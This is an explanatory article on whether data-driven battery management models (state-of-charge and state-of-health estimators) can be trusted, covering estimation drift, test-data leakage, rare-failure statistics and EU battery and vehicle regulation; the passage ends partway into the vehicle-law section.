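# Explainable AI in battery management: what interpretability is needed before data-driven models are trusted

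## What does a battery management system do, and where do learned models enter it?

A battery management system (BMS) is the electronics and software that measure a battery's voltage, current and temperature, estimate its condition and keep it within safe limits. Every electric car has one, as do the grid batteries that power companies use to balance supply and demand. No sensor can directly measure much of what drivers and operators want to know, such as how much charge is left or how long the battery will last, so the BMS has to calculate it. Engineers used to base those calculations on battery equations alone, but more and more now train data-driven models instead, which learn from measurements how to turn inputs into outputs.

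Explainable AI methods aim to show how a learned model turns its inputs into an output. Battery management needs them because the output can help determine when charging stops, when a warning light comes on or when a technician replaces a module.

### The cell and how it fails

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, typically graphite on the negative side and a metal oxide or phosphate on the positive side. A thin porous separator keeps them apart, and a liquid electrolyte fills the space between them. During charging, lithium ions leave the positive electrode, cross the electrolyte and slide between the carbon layers of the graphite. During discharge they travel back, while electrons flow through the outer circuit and power a load such as a motor. The terminal voltage depends on how much lithium each electrode holds, which is why voltage measurements can be used to estimate charge.

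During charging, lithium ions can reach the graphite electrode faster than it can absorb them and settle on its surface as lithium metal. This lithium plating occurs mostly in the cold, at high current and during overcharge, according to *Microstructure-Resolved Modeling to Predicting and Regulating Lithium Plating-Stripping Dynamics on Graphite Electrodes*. Some of the metal loses contact with the electrode, so the cell permanently loses capacity. The rest can grow into needles that short the cell. Plated lithium also lowers the temperature at which thermal runaway begins.

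Thermal runaway is a chain of heat-producing reactions that speed up as the cell gets hotter. *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries* (Nan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages. In the slow first stage, between about 80 and 110 °C, the protective film on the graphite breaks down and the cell warms by less than 0.05 °C a minute. This can last for minutes or days. If the heat does not escape, the separator melts at about 130 °C and the electrodes touch. Above 200 °C some positive electrodes release oxygen, which reacts with the electrolyte. The temperature then passes 800 °C within seconds, so software can do something useful only in the slow stage.

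Overcharging can start this sequence. *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Yang, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mao and colleagues charged nickel-manganese-cobalt cells past 170 percent of their capacity. The positive electrode released oxygen, lithium plated onto the graphite, and the electrolyte decomposed into gas. The cells ruptured, and about 20 seconds later the core temperature surged above 200 °C.

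State of charge (SOC) is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of what it can hold now. An SOC estimate that is too low can cause an overcharge. If the BMS reports 90 percent when the true figure is 98, a charger that stops at a reported 100 percent will add another 10 points and take the cell to 108. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Swedish research institute RISE, links an SOC estimate that is too low to the most severe hazard in its analysis, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

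A separate voltage limit should cut the charge off before that happens. The estimate still matters below that limit because a BMS commonly chooses the charging current from SOC and temperature. An SOC estimate that is too low then permits a current high enough to plate lithium, even while every voltage stays within bounds. Since 108 percent is far below 170, the more likely result of such an error is plating that builds up over many charges. An SOC estimate that is too high strands the driver and can drain the cell so deeply that copper dissolves from its current collector and later forms a short.

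Yang and colleagues note that fires are rare, but they list 23 in South Korean grid batteries between 2017 and 2019. They attribute these fires to environmental factors combined with defects in installation, power electronics and the BMS. The fires led to the shutdown of 522 units.

### What the sensors leave out

The BMS measures little beyond voltage, current and temperature. Schoklitsch (2026), in *New Battery Management System Makes Electric Car Batteries Safer and More Durable*, an announcement from Graz University of Technology, says that monitoring in electric cars has so far relied on these measurements alone, and that aging and damage could be checked only externally. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Level Data-Driven Battery Management*, regard this limited sensing as a primary obstacle, because a cell's safety and lifetime depend on its internal temperature, pressure and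 electrode potentials.

Besides SOC, the BMS or the software above it must infer how far the battery has aged. State of health (SOH) measures this, usually as present capacity divided by capacity when new. A cell that held 60 ampere-hours (Ah) when new and holds 51 Ah today has an SOH of 85 percent; if 25.5 Ah remain in it, its SOC is 50 percent. Remaining useful life (RUL) is the predicted number of cycles or years until the battery reaches a set end-of-life limit, often an SOH of 80 percent. The BMS or the software above it must also detect early faults, such as one cell that loses charge faster than its neighbors or a rack that runs slightly warmer each week under the same load.

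SOC changes within minutes and SOH over years. An error in estimated SOC may therefore be detected at the next full charge, while an error in predicted RUL can go unnoticed for most of the battery's life.

### Counting charge, and why the count drifts

The simplest way to track SOC is to add up the current, a method with the name coulomb counting:

$$\mathrm{SOC}(t) = \mathrm{SOC}(0) - \frac{1}{Q}\int_0^t I(\tau)\,d\tau$$

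$I$ is the discharge current in amperes (negative during charging), $Q$ is the present capacity in ampere-hours, and time is in hours. A chip approximates the integral with a running sum. At each sample, the software multiplies the current by the sampling interval, divides by $Q$, and subtracts the result from the previous SOC.

Any steady error in the measured current accumulates in that sum. If the sensor on a 60 Ah cell reads 0.5 A too high in the discharge direction, the count is wrong by 0.5 × 10 = 5 Ah after 10 hours, which is 8.3 percentage points of SOC. Random noise partly cancels over time, but an offset does not, so after 20 hours the error is 16.7 points. This sensor overstates discharge and understates charge, so the reported SOC falls below the true one, which is the dangerous direction.

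The other two terms in the formula can also be wrong. If the starting value SOC(0) is 5 points off, every later value is 5 points off. If $Q$ is out of date, the count is scaled wrongly. When the 60 Ah cell has aged to 51 Ah and the software still divides by 60, the display shows 15 percent when the cell is empty. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multitask Battery Management with Flexible Pretraining*, trace part of the accumulated error in their vehicle data to another source, charging current that feeds the air conditioner and cooling system as well as the battery.

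So the count needs an outside correction, usually from the resting voltage. After a cell has been disconnected for long enough, its terminal voltage settles at the open-circuit voltage, which corresponds to a particular SOC on a curve that engineers measure in advance. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) uses a reading only after at least an hour of rest, and only on the steep parts of the curve, where a small voltage error causes only a small SOC error.

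Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells are cheap, durable and comparatively safe, and *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) puts their share of the storage market at about 80 percent in 2023. However, their voltage barely changes between nearly empty and nearly full. *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (2026) reports that cell voltage rose by only 100 mV between 34 and 90 percent state of charge (SOC), or 1.8 mV per point. A voltage error of 10 mV corresponds to 6 to 15 points of SOC, depending on the part of the plateau. LFP cells also show hysteresis, so even after a long rest their voltage differs by roughly 10 mV depending on whether they were last charged or discharged.

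On this plateau, the 8.3-point error in the drift example corresponds to a resting-voltage difference of 6 to 15 mV, about as much as hysteresis alone causes, so the voltage is not a reliable check on the count. The kart's builders reset their count at the end of a full charge. That works for a battery that often fills up, but much less well for a grid battery that stays near the middle of its range for weeks.

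Field data suggest that state-of-charge errors can be large. Accure's *State of Charge (SOC) estimation errors for LFP batteries can exceed 15%* draws on data from more than 15 GWh of batteries, and the Stanford Sustainability Accelerator's *Fast and accurate state-of-charge estimation for lithium iron phosphate batteries* gives 30 percent as the upper end in real deployments. These figures are worst cases, not averages, and Accure sells analytics software that corrects such errors, but the flat voltage curve of LFP cells makes errors of this size plausible.

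### Conventional and learned estimators

Engineers have two established ways to improve on coulomb counting and three main families of learned model. They differ first in their inputs and outputs.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent circuit with Kalman filter | Current, voltage, temperature; the resting-voltage curve; fitted resistances and capacitances | SOC with an error margin, sometimes also resistance or capacity |
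| Electrochemical model | Current, temperature; physical parameters such as diffusion rates and particle sizes | Voltage, lithium concentration in each electrode (and so SOC), potential at the graphite surface |
| Tree ensemble | A row of features, such as mean temperature or the shape of the last charging curve | One number: SOC, SOH or RUL |
| Recurrent network | A window of recent voltage, current and temperature samples | SOC at the end of the window |
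| Transformer | A long sequence of measurements, up to many charging cycles | SOC, SOH, RUL or a future capacity curve |

An equivalent circuit stands in for the cell with a voltage source and a few resistors and capacitors. A Kalman filter then combines it with coulomb counting. At each step the count gives a provisional SOC, and the circuit turns that SOC into an expected terminal voltage. The filter compares this with the measured voltage and moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference:

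$$\mathrm{SOC} \leftarrow \mathrm{SOC} + K\,(V_{\text{measured}} - V_{\text{expected}})$$

The filter recomputes the gain $K$ as it runs, and $K$ shrinks as the resting-voltage curve flattens. On the LFP plateau, the slope and $K$ are both close to zero, so the filter relies almost entirely on coulomb counting, which drifts. If an engineer forces $K$ higher, a model error of a few millivolts causes an SOC error of several percentage points.

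An electrochemical model replaces the circuit with equations for how lithium diffuses and reacts inside the electrodes. It needs more computing power and many parameters that are hard to measure, but its internal quantities have physical meaning, and one of them, the potential at the graphite surface, is directly relevant to lithium plating. The flat voltage curve of LFP cells remains a problem for this type of model. *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (2025) combines such a model with filters for LFP cells, on the grounds that parameter fitting cannot remove errors from biased sensors, a mismatched voltage curve or dynamics missing from the equations.

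The learned methods do not use the equations. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, averages or adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each a chain of threshold tests on the features. It has no memory, so any information about the battery's history has to be included as a feature. For SOH, Wei and colleagues describe features from incremental capacity curves. These curves plot the charge a cell takes in per step of voltage, and their peaks shrink as the cell ages. But such a curve requires a complete charge at constant current, and people usually plug in long before the battery is empty.

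A recurrent network processes measurements in order and carries an internal state from one step to the next. The most common version in this field is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The LSTM that Skoglund and colleagues examined takes 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature and returns one SOC percentage. Its training data came from six mixed discharge cycles of a single cell type.

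The car-parts supplier Marelli has gone further toward production. Di Dio, in *Advanced Battery State of Charge Estimation with AI*, reports that the company trained an LSTM on simulated driving, cut its more than 10,000 parameters by 70 percent and ran it on real BMS hardware connected to a simulated battery. The error on a standard driving cycle was 0.29 points of SOC. The simulation assumed new cells, temperatures of 25 and 35 °C, and perfect sensors. Because the sensors had no offset, which is what makes coulomb counting drift, the reference SOC calculated by coulomb counting was exact. In field data that reference drifts, and a network that fits it closely will reproduce the drift.

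A transformer computes how strongly each point in a sequence should influence every other point, which suits long histories. Developers also pretrain large transformers on data from many batteries and then adapt them to several tasks. Lu and colleagues pretrain one model for multiple battery-management tasks on data from vehicles and grid storage. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes the area as nascent and recommends supplementing laboratory cycling with field data, meaning measurements from batteries in ordinary use.

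### Four places where a model can act

How much a learned model matters for safety depends on where its output goes. A model can be part of the hard protection limits, which disconnect the battery when a voltage, current or temperature crosses a fixed threshold. It can estimate SOC onboard, which is used to set the charging current and the range shown on the dashboard. It can run in the cloud and compare batteries across whole fleets. Or it can produce advice that a person reads before deciding. Protection has to act immediately and without a human, whereas a maintenance engineer has days to question a recommendation and have the battery inspected.

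The protective logic in deployed battery management systems (BMSs) is conventional. *The State of BESS Analytics* (2026), a sponsored article on battery energy storage systems (BESS) by the analytics vendor PowerUp, describes a BMS that raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a safety threshold, and analytics software that does not change this logic. Skoglund and colleagues would keep even a learned estimator inside a conventional safety cage, a simple monitor that can override it.

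Onboard estimation is mostly conventional too. For grid batteries, Energy-Storage.News' *If you don't have the right analysis, you'll be wasting time* (2025) describes the traditional approach as coulomb counting plus a voltage-based method. Cavus, Dissanayake and Bell (2025), in *Next Generation of Electric Vehicles*, describe traditional designs in cars as deterministic models and rules. Learned estimators have run on real hardware, but mostly in trials. *Battery Cloud with Advanced Algorithms* (2022) reports a neural network trained on cloud data, loaded onto an onboard BMS and tested in a vehicle. The EU project NEMO, which ran until 2026, trained models on deliberately deformed cells so that a BMS could recognize damage. Schoklitsch reports a single-module demonstrator and a follow-up project to bring it closer to industrial use.

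Learned models have advanced furthest in the cloud, where computing power is plentiful and a mistake does not directly open or close a switch. Fleet software can compare one battery with hundreds of others, which no onboard BMS can do. Energy-Storage.News' *SOC errors in LFP batteries are draining revenue* reports that leading operators are adopting such platforms to correct SOC, and cites an estimate by Accure and the research firm Modo Energy that a 20 percent SOC error can cost up to 11 percent of revenue. The commercial effects also extend to insurance. The British storage investor Gore Street added Accure's analytics to its UK batteries and negotiated better insurance terms, as Critchley (2026) reports in *Modelling approaches to detecting and preventing thermal runaway risk in Li-ion BESS*.

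Advice to operators usually comes from the same platforms. PowerUp gives the examples of a weak cell that limits its neighbors, a rack that drags down a power converter, and a cooling circuit that drifts while every temperature stays below the alarm threshold. The company says it finds early warning signs in the cooling or ventilation of 75 percent of sites, though it has a commercial interest in that figure because it sells the remedy. It also advertises electrochemical models as the core of its product and contrasts itself with AI platforms that cannot always explain the chemistry behind their results. Because explainability has become a selling point, the term needs a precise definition.

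### Attribution, interpretable model, verified model

An attribution is a score, computed after training, for how much an input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a network estimates SOC at 62 percent and its average output is 50. An attribution method might divide the 12-point difference into +9 for voltage, +4 for current and −1 for temperature. SHAP and LIME are the common methods. The scores apply only to that one prediction, and they can look sensible even if the network fails at −10 °C.

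An interpretable model is one whose rule a person can read and check without a separate explanation method. Coulomb counting is the extreme case, since anyone who reads its formula can see that a current offset will accumulate and that an outdated capacity will distort the result. A readable rule can still be inaccurate, and the estimate for the 60 Ah cell was off by 8.3 percentage points after 10 hours.

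A model is verified when engineers have shown, by proof or systematic testing, that it meets a specification, which is a required property written precisely enough to test or prove. For example, a specification might require that the SOC estimate stay between 0 and 100 percent for every voltage, current and temperature the sensors can report, or that it never fall while the battery is charging. A network with thousands of weights might satisfy both requirements even if people can't follow how it reaches its estimates. But Skoglund and colleagues consider most machine-learned models too opaque for inspection or formal methods to establish whether they meet their safety requirements. They list explainability techniques, which can make a model's decisions "semi-transparent", as one of several kinds of test.

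A model is physically valid if its predictions obey the relevant battery physics over the whole range in which it will be used. Having both properties is far from enough to ensure this, since a model that returned 50 percent whatever the battery did would have both.

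## Why is a low test error not enough to trust a battery model?

Developers usually offer an accuracy test as evidence for a battery model. They hold back some of their measurements, run the trained model on them and report how far its estimates fall from the measured values, often as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses. This test would catch a model that gave the same estimate whatever the battery did. But the result is an average over the held-back data, and it gives little information about conditions missing from those data or failures too rare to appear in them.

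### The argument for transparent predictors

Advocates of transparent battery models first point to the consequences of an error. Ding, von Jouanne and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of AI Applications in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, conclude that electric cars need interpretable outputs because regulators, fault investigators and users all have to rely on them, while many of the most accurate state-of-health models are black boxes. *A Review of the Applications of Explainable Machine Learning for Lithium–Ion Batteries* (2023) says explanations could help engineers find a flaw and its cause before release, or work out why a model made a wrong decision after an accident.

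*Interpretable Battery Aging without Extra Tests via Neural-Assisted Physics-based Modelling* (2026) argues that operators struggle to act on a health prediction that comes without a reason. A predicted SOH of 82 percent might call for gentler charging if the cause is lithium plating, or for a cooler parking place if the cause is heat.

A low test error can also mislead because dangerous faults are rare and test data contain few of them. If 5 packs in 1,000 are faulty, a classifier that calls every pack healthy is 99.5 percent accurate. Li, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots*, found this problem in data from 99 electric cars in ordinary use. Engineers had recalled cars with fault logs and tested or dismantled their packs to find out what was wrong. The simpler models in the study reached high accuracy mainly by fitting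 the fault-free majority, and they missed rare faults.

Li and colleagues' classifier scored 0.96 on accuracy but 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faults caught. Its false-positive rate was at most 3 percent. If one car in 10,000 has an internal short circuit and each car is checked once, a 3 percent rate would produce about 300 false alarms for every real fault. The labels also came from cars that already had fault logs, so a fault that left no log could not be labeled as one.

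Finally, developers cannot tell where an opaque model will fail unless they add a separate check for unfamiliar data. *TIDE* (2026) tested two neural networks that estimated SOH with competitive accuracy. When the researchers changed one input at a time, the estimates violated expected aging behavior in an average of 61.69 percent of cases for one network and 31.94 percent for the other. For one input, one of the networks did so in 91.9 percent of cases. The networks' test errors did not reveal these violations. Some of the violations may be harmless, because inputs change together in a real cell and some of the tested combinations may never occur, a problem that also affects SHAP scores.

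### When one cell is in both the training and the test data

A cell's capacity barely changes from one cycle to the next. If a developer randomly shuffles all the cycles from a group of cells and sets aside a fifth for testing, about 96 percent of the test cycles will have an adjacent cycle from the same cell in the training data. A model can then get a low test error by interpolating between adjacent cycles, which it cannot do for a new battery. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, because the training data contain information about the test answers.

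Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Charging phase health indicators for battery state-of-health estimation*, compared two ways of splitting data into training and test sets, using 623 cycles from four cells that NASA had aged at about 24 °C. They first split the cycles at random. Then they trained on three cells and tested on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every cell.

| Model | RMSE in SOH, cycles split at random | RMSE in SOH, whole cell held out |
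|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.12% | 5.08% |
| XGBoost | 2.22% | 4.65% |
| CatBoost | 2.23% | 5.07% |
| LightGBM | 2.30% | 4.63% |

The average error rose by 119 percent, from 2.22 to 4.86. Random forest went from best to worst and LightGBM from worst to best. A leaky test can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model, although the differences between models are small and the comparison covers only four cells. LightGBM's error ranged from 3.30 percent on one cell to 6.37 percent on another. When Le and Nguyen trained on early cycles and tested on late ones, the models did worse than always guessing the average SOH.

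Some developers now guard against leakage. *Quantum-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks via Variational Quantum Gating* (2026) keeps all of a cell's cycles on one side of the split and computes its scaling constants only from the training cells. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a synthetic dataset for diagnosing cells from magnetic measurements, deliberately includes a leaky split so that users can measure how much leakage inflates results. In that split, 59 cells appear in more than one subset, and the documentation warns that models trained on it will look "artificially strong".

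Training and testing on different cycles from the same cell is legitimate if the question is how a battery with a known history will develop. *Deep learning for state estimation of commercial sodium-ion batteries* (2025) trains on the first 70 percent of each cell's cycles and tests on the last 20 percent, and nearly all its predictions closely match the measurements. This does not show how well the model would work on a cell whose history it had not seen. Many of the cells had also barely aged, so the data contained few examples of worn batteries.

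Leakage can also come through the inputs. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) compares RUL models with and without features taken from a cell's complete aging curve, such as the knee, the cycle at which capacity loss speeds up. Adding these features reduced the RMSE from 2.05 to 0.15. But the knee's position isn't known while the battery is still in use, and according to the paper, such features may encode the end of life. An expert would probably accept a SHAP ranking with the knee at the top, so the ranking alone might not reveal the leakage.

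Even testing a model on cells it wasn't trained on can be too easy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning bridging battery field data and laboratory data*, used 228 cells under 76 test conditions, with three cells per condition. They trained on two cells from every condition and tested on the third, so for each test cell, the training data included two cells that had aged in the same way. Their "field data" were also laboratory measurements, taken at other temperatures and charge levels.

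*BatteryMFormer* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test that held out whole aging conditions. Its model predicted SOH curves with an average error of 2.25 percent on a set of 963 lithium-ion cells under 466 conditions, which is good evidence that a learned model can generalize within the laboratory. But results in the same experiments could be unstable. A competing model, PatchMLP, had an error of 2.8 percent on that set. When the researchers trained it from scratch on 27 large commercial cells, its error was 23.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points between held-out conditions. It did well on some conditions and very badly on others, and an operator could not tell from the average which kind of condition a given battery was in.

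### When cycle count stands in for aging

A laboratory rig usually repeats the same charge and discharge until the cell wears out. The cycle count therefore rises as capacity falls, and a model can reach a low error by relying largely on that count. Ding and colleagues list cycle count among the usual inputs to a random forest.

A car battery also ages while parked, especially if it is hot and nearly full. *Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries* (2024) points out that most electric cars are idle most of the time, and that models trained on accelerated cycling do not account for this calendar aging. Their lifetime predictions may therefore be too optimistic.

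In *Understanding lithium ion battery degradation*, constant-current cycling of cells from the Volkswagen ID.3 covered the 160,000 km of the carmaker's warranty in 14 weeks, while simulated commuting took 1.5 years. A driver who covers 16,000 km a year needs ten years to travel the same distance. A model whose only measure of use is cycles or kilometers would receive the same input for the 14-week-old battery and the ten-year-old one.

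Two cells with a similar state of health (SOH) can behave differently. In *The future of battery data and the state of health*, von Bülow, Heinrich and Paxton (2024) describe two cells that Hartmann and colleagues stored for 150 days, one fully charged at 45 °C and the other 80 percent charged at 60 °C. Their capacities were similar afterwards, but one cell's capacity collapsed when the researchers fast-charged them. A model could estimate the SOH of both cells perfectly and still have no basis for predicting which would fail. Von Bülow and colleagues propose replacing the single SOH number with a list that includes resistance, energy and a record of past use.

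### From the laboratory to the road

Real use varies far more than a test program. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (Zhao and Træholt, 2026) compared laboratory datasets with records from an electric-car fleet. The typical charge in that fleet started at 38 percent SOC and ended at 96 percent, and 57 percent of charges ended at 95 percent or more. The median car covered 137 km a day, or about 50,000 km a year if it ran every day. Few private cars drive that much, so a model fitted to this fleet might not suit them either.

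Constant cycling can also make cells look more worn than they are. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) cycled cells with a constant load and with a driving profile recorded in a car, keeping the average discharge power and the charging the same. TUM's *Neue Studie des Lehrstuhls für Fahrzeugtechnik* reports that the constant load caused much stronger degradation, but that the cells recovered almost completely over 15 months of rest. A model trained on such tests predicts a loss that is partly temporary.

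Cosmos' *EV battery lifetime is longer in the real world, not the lab* reports on a Stanford study in which realistic driving, with its braking and long rests, made cells last longer than standard tests suggested. So laboratory data can make a model too pessimistic, because constant loads exaggerate wear, or too optimistic, because short tests leave out years of parking. Since the error can go in either direction, a fixed safety margin cannot correct for it.

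Several studies have measured what happens to a model's error when its data change:

- *Probabilistic Hysteresis Factor Prediction for Electric Vehicle Batteries with Graphite Anodes* (2026) reports a network trained on data from one vehicle project and tested on another. Its loss was 415.9 percent higher than that of a network trained on the second project, or about five times as high. The two projects may have used different cell chemistries, which could explain part of the gap.
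- *Battery health prognosis using Physics-informed neural network with Quantum Feature mapping* (2026) moved a model between four battery datasets. The error was high for every pair until the researchers retrained the model briefly on data from the new set, which often cut it about tenfold. This model already included physical equations, which developers hope will improve extrapolation.
- *Hybrid Fusion for Battery Degradation Diagnostics Using Minimal Real-World Data* (2024) reports that an SOH error of 2.33 percent fell to 1.02 percent after retraining on 45 short measurements from two other batteries.

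These results suggest that a little local data can recover much of the lost accuracy, but an operator who does not know that conditions have changed has no reason to collect it.

A model that works on single cells may also fail on whole packs. von Bülow and colleagues cite a method that estimated SOH successfully for a single cell but gave no usable result for the full battery system. *Detecting faulty lithium-ion cells in large-scale parallel battery packs using current distributions* describes a fault classifier trained on simulations of 74 cells connected in parallel. In one sensor arrangement, it detected every faulty pack in a physical experiment but also flagged the healthy one.

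### A fire that the battery's monitor did not prevent

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. The battery served the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies the aircraft with electricity on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in 2014.

The battery's monitoring unit, which used conventional electronics and no learned model, tracked voltages and could stop charging. Damage to its circuit boards limited what investigators could learn from it. Flight recorder data showed that the battery had not exceeded its design voltage of 32 V.

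The NTSB attributed the fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which went into thermal runaway and set off its neighbors. It faulted Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of such a short, and the Federal Aviation Administration for missing this during certification. It did not name the monitoring unit as the cause, but it found that more accurate cell temperature measurements and better monitoring and recording of temperature and voltage could help operators detect overheating in time. A more accurate estimator using the same sensors would still have been limited by their measurements.

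Before certification, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Nine days after the Boston fire, a battery on another 787 failed in Japan, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two such events in that many hours was about 1 in 20,000. In Boeing's tests, failure had not spread from cell to cell, but the tests did not reproduce the short circuit that occurred in service.

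### Could enough testing be a substitute?

Engineers and doctors rely on many things they cannot fully explain. Surgeons used ether for generations without an agreed account of how it worked, and battery makers depend on the protective film on graphite although chemists still debate its structure. An accuracy test directly measures what a user cares about, whereas an explanation is indirect evidence and can be wrong. The 2023 review argues for explainable models but acknowledges that an interpretable model with poor performance does not make a battery safe. If the main fault of today's tests is that they are unrepresentative, the natural remedy is more representative tests. Such tests are becoming easier to build. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) cites datasets from electric cars, off-grid solar systems and second-life batteries.

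A low test error is largely enough to trust a model that gives maintenance advice. Le and Nguyen note that a state-of-health (SOH) error of several percent is often good enough for scheduling a replacement. Errors of that size are common, so a test on a few hundred representative batteries can measure them, and a technician can check a battery's capacity before replacing it.

Rare and dangerous failures are different. Suppose a model causes such failures at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per battery-year, meaning one battery in use for one year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ battery-years is

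$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

If batteries fail at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ battery-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a record with no failures, the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is $\lambda = \ln(20)/n$, or about $3/n$. A developer therefore needs about three million battery-years without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million per year. That takes a million cars for three years, or 1,000 laboratory batteries for 3,000 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million battery-years.

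Existing datasets are much smaller than this. If each of the 99 cars that Li and colleagues studied had run for a full year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent a year. Under the same rule, supporting Boeing's figure of one event in 10 million flight hours would take 30 million hours without an event.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the rate stays constant and that future batteries resemble the tested ones. A million new cars driven for three years provide no data on ten-year-old batteries. If the developer retrains the model, the old record no longer strictly applies to the new version. Simulation can add test hours cheaply, but only for faults that someone has anticipated.

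Transparency does not make up for having too few battery-years of data. An attribution score for one estimate guarantees nothing about the next. A readable rule helps when engineers can use it to exclude a kind of failure for every input, or to calculate how large an error can become, as they can for drift in coulomb counting.

Another way to reduce the testing needed is to put the learned model inside a safety cage that catches its dangerous errors. Suppose the model makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 battery-years, and the cage misses at most one such error in 1,000. Together they would have at most one dangerous failure in a million battery-years. Supporting the first figure takes about 3,000 battery-years without a dangerous error, and supporting the second takes catching all of about 3,000 errors deliberately provoked on a test bench. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if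 the model and the cage fail independently, and they can fail together if both read the same faulty voltage sensor.

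## Does the law require a battery model to be explainable?

No European law requires a manufacturer to show how a battery model arrived at a particular estimate. Battery law requires manufacturers to store and share health data. Vehicle law requires the health figure that a car reports to be checked against a measured one. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that professional users be able to interpret the output of systems it classes as high-risk. This requirement applies directly to few battery models.

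### Battery law: the data without the reasoning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2023), usually called the Batteries Regulation, covers nearly every battery sold in the Union. Since 18 August 2024, Article 14 has required the battery management systems of electric vehicles, stationary storage systems and light vehicles such as e-bikes to hold up-to-date data on battery health and expected lifetime. Annex VII lists the parameters.

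| | Electric vehicles | Stationary storage, e-bikes and e-scooters |
|---|---|---|
| State of health | State of certified energy | Remaining capacity; change in self-discharge; where possible, remaining power, round-trip efficiency and ohmic resistance |
| Expected lifetime | None listed | Date of manufacture and, where appropriate, of first use; energy and charge throughput; harmful events such as deep discharges or time at extreme temperatures; number of full equivalent cycles |

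State of certified energy (SOCE) is the energy a battery can deliver now as a percentage of the energy certified when it was new. If a car was certified at 60 kWh and now delivers 51 kWh, its SOCE is 85 percent.

For some of these entries, the BMS only has to add up the energy that passes through the battery or count deep discharges. But it usually has to estimate remaining capacity, because a battery in service rarely goes through the full discharge needed to measure it. The regulation lets the manufacturer use a formula, a Kalman filter or a neural network for this estimate.

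The battery's owner can read the data at any time, and so can independent repairers, waste companies and others acting for the owner. Access is for selling the battery's storage on energy markets, judging its residual value or remaining life, and preparing it for reuse, repurposing or remanufacturing. It is read-only and must respect the manufacturer's intellectual property. The buyer of a used grid battery can read, for example, that its remaining capacity is 82 percent, but Article 14 gives the buyer no right to the algorithm that produced the estimate, its training data or its error rate.

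Companies that repurpose a battery can replace its estimator, because the BMS must have a reset function that lets them load different software. The original manufacturer is not liable for safety or functional faults attributable to that software.

The legal definitions also leave room for different estimates. The regulation defines SOH only as a measure of a battery's general condition and its ability to perform compared with its initial state. It defines SOC as available energy relative to rated capacity, whereas engineers usually divide by the battery's current capacity. When a 60 Ah cell that has aged to 51 Ah is full, its SOC is 100 percent under the usual engineering definition but only about 85 percent under the legal one.

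Article 15 comes closest to regulating the method, because it requires the tests, measurements and calculations that show compliance to be reliable, accurate and reproducible, with results of low uncertainty. A neural network could meet that standard even if nobody understood its weights. Manufacturers must also write technical documentation, including any explanations needed to understand the battery's design and operation. Those explanations could cover the SOC algorithm, but the documentation is for national authorities. For the Article 14 requirements, a manufacturer may certify its own compliance.

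Stationary storage must also pass safety tests, including one for overcharge protection. The manufacturer must assess hazards that the listed tests don't cover and provide evidence that it has mitigated them. An SOC estimator that fails in the cold could be such a hazard. But the regulation requires successful tests, not an explanation of how the estimator works.

### The battery passport

From 18 February 2027, every new battery for an electric vehicle, e-bike or e-scooter, and every new industrial battery above 2 kWh, must have a battery passport, an electronic record that buyers can open with a QR code. The European Commission's *Batteries* page on the passport still gives that start date. The record will include SOH, the number of charging cycles, accidents, and periodic readings of temperature and SOC. Only people with a "legitimate interest" will be able to see these data for an individual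 battery.

The Commission's guidance of August 2026 lists 71 data points and adds no legal duties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026). One health figure, SOCE, is reported for an electric-vehicle battery and five different ones for an e-bike battery, according to Battery Business Insights' *Why the EU's Battery Passport Is Smaller Than You Were Told* (2026). The guidance's introduction, reprinted in Certifico's *Digital Batteries Passport* (2026), leaves fuller definitions, units and formats to possible later versions. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply and publish health figures that a buyer cannot compare.

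The company that places a battery on the market must keep its passport accurate, complete and up to date. The passport must include the reference test used for the battery's expected lifetime in cycles. It has no entry for a reference test for an individual battery's state of health (SOH), so a buyer will see the SOH estimate without the method or the margin of error.

### Vehicle law: checking the monitor against a measurement

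For cars, regulators have written rules for testing whether the battery health estimate is accurate. United Nations Global Technical Regulation No. 22 (GTR 22), adopted in 2022, covers battery durability in electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, and countries write it into their own law. Manufacturers must fit a monitor that estimates the battery's state of certified energy (SOCE), its remaining usable energy as a percentage of the certified value. Testers check the estimate on cars that customers have been driving.

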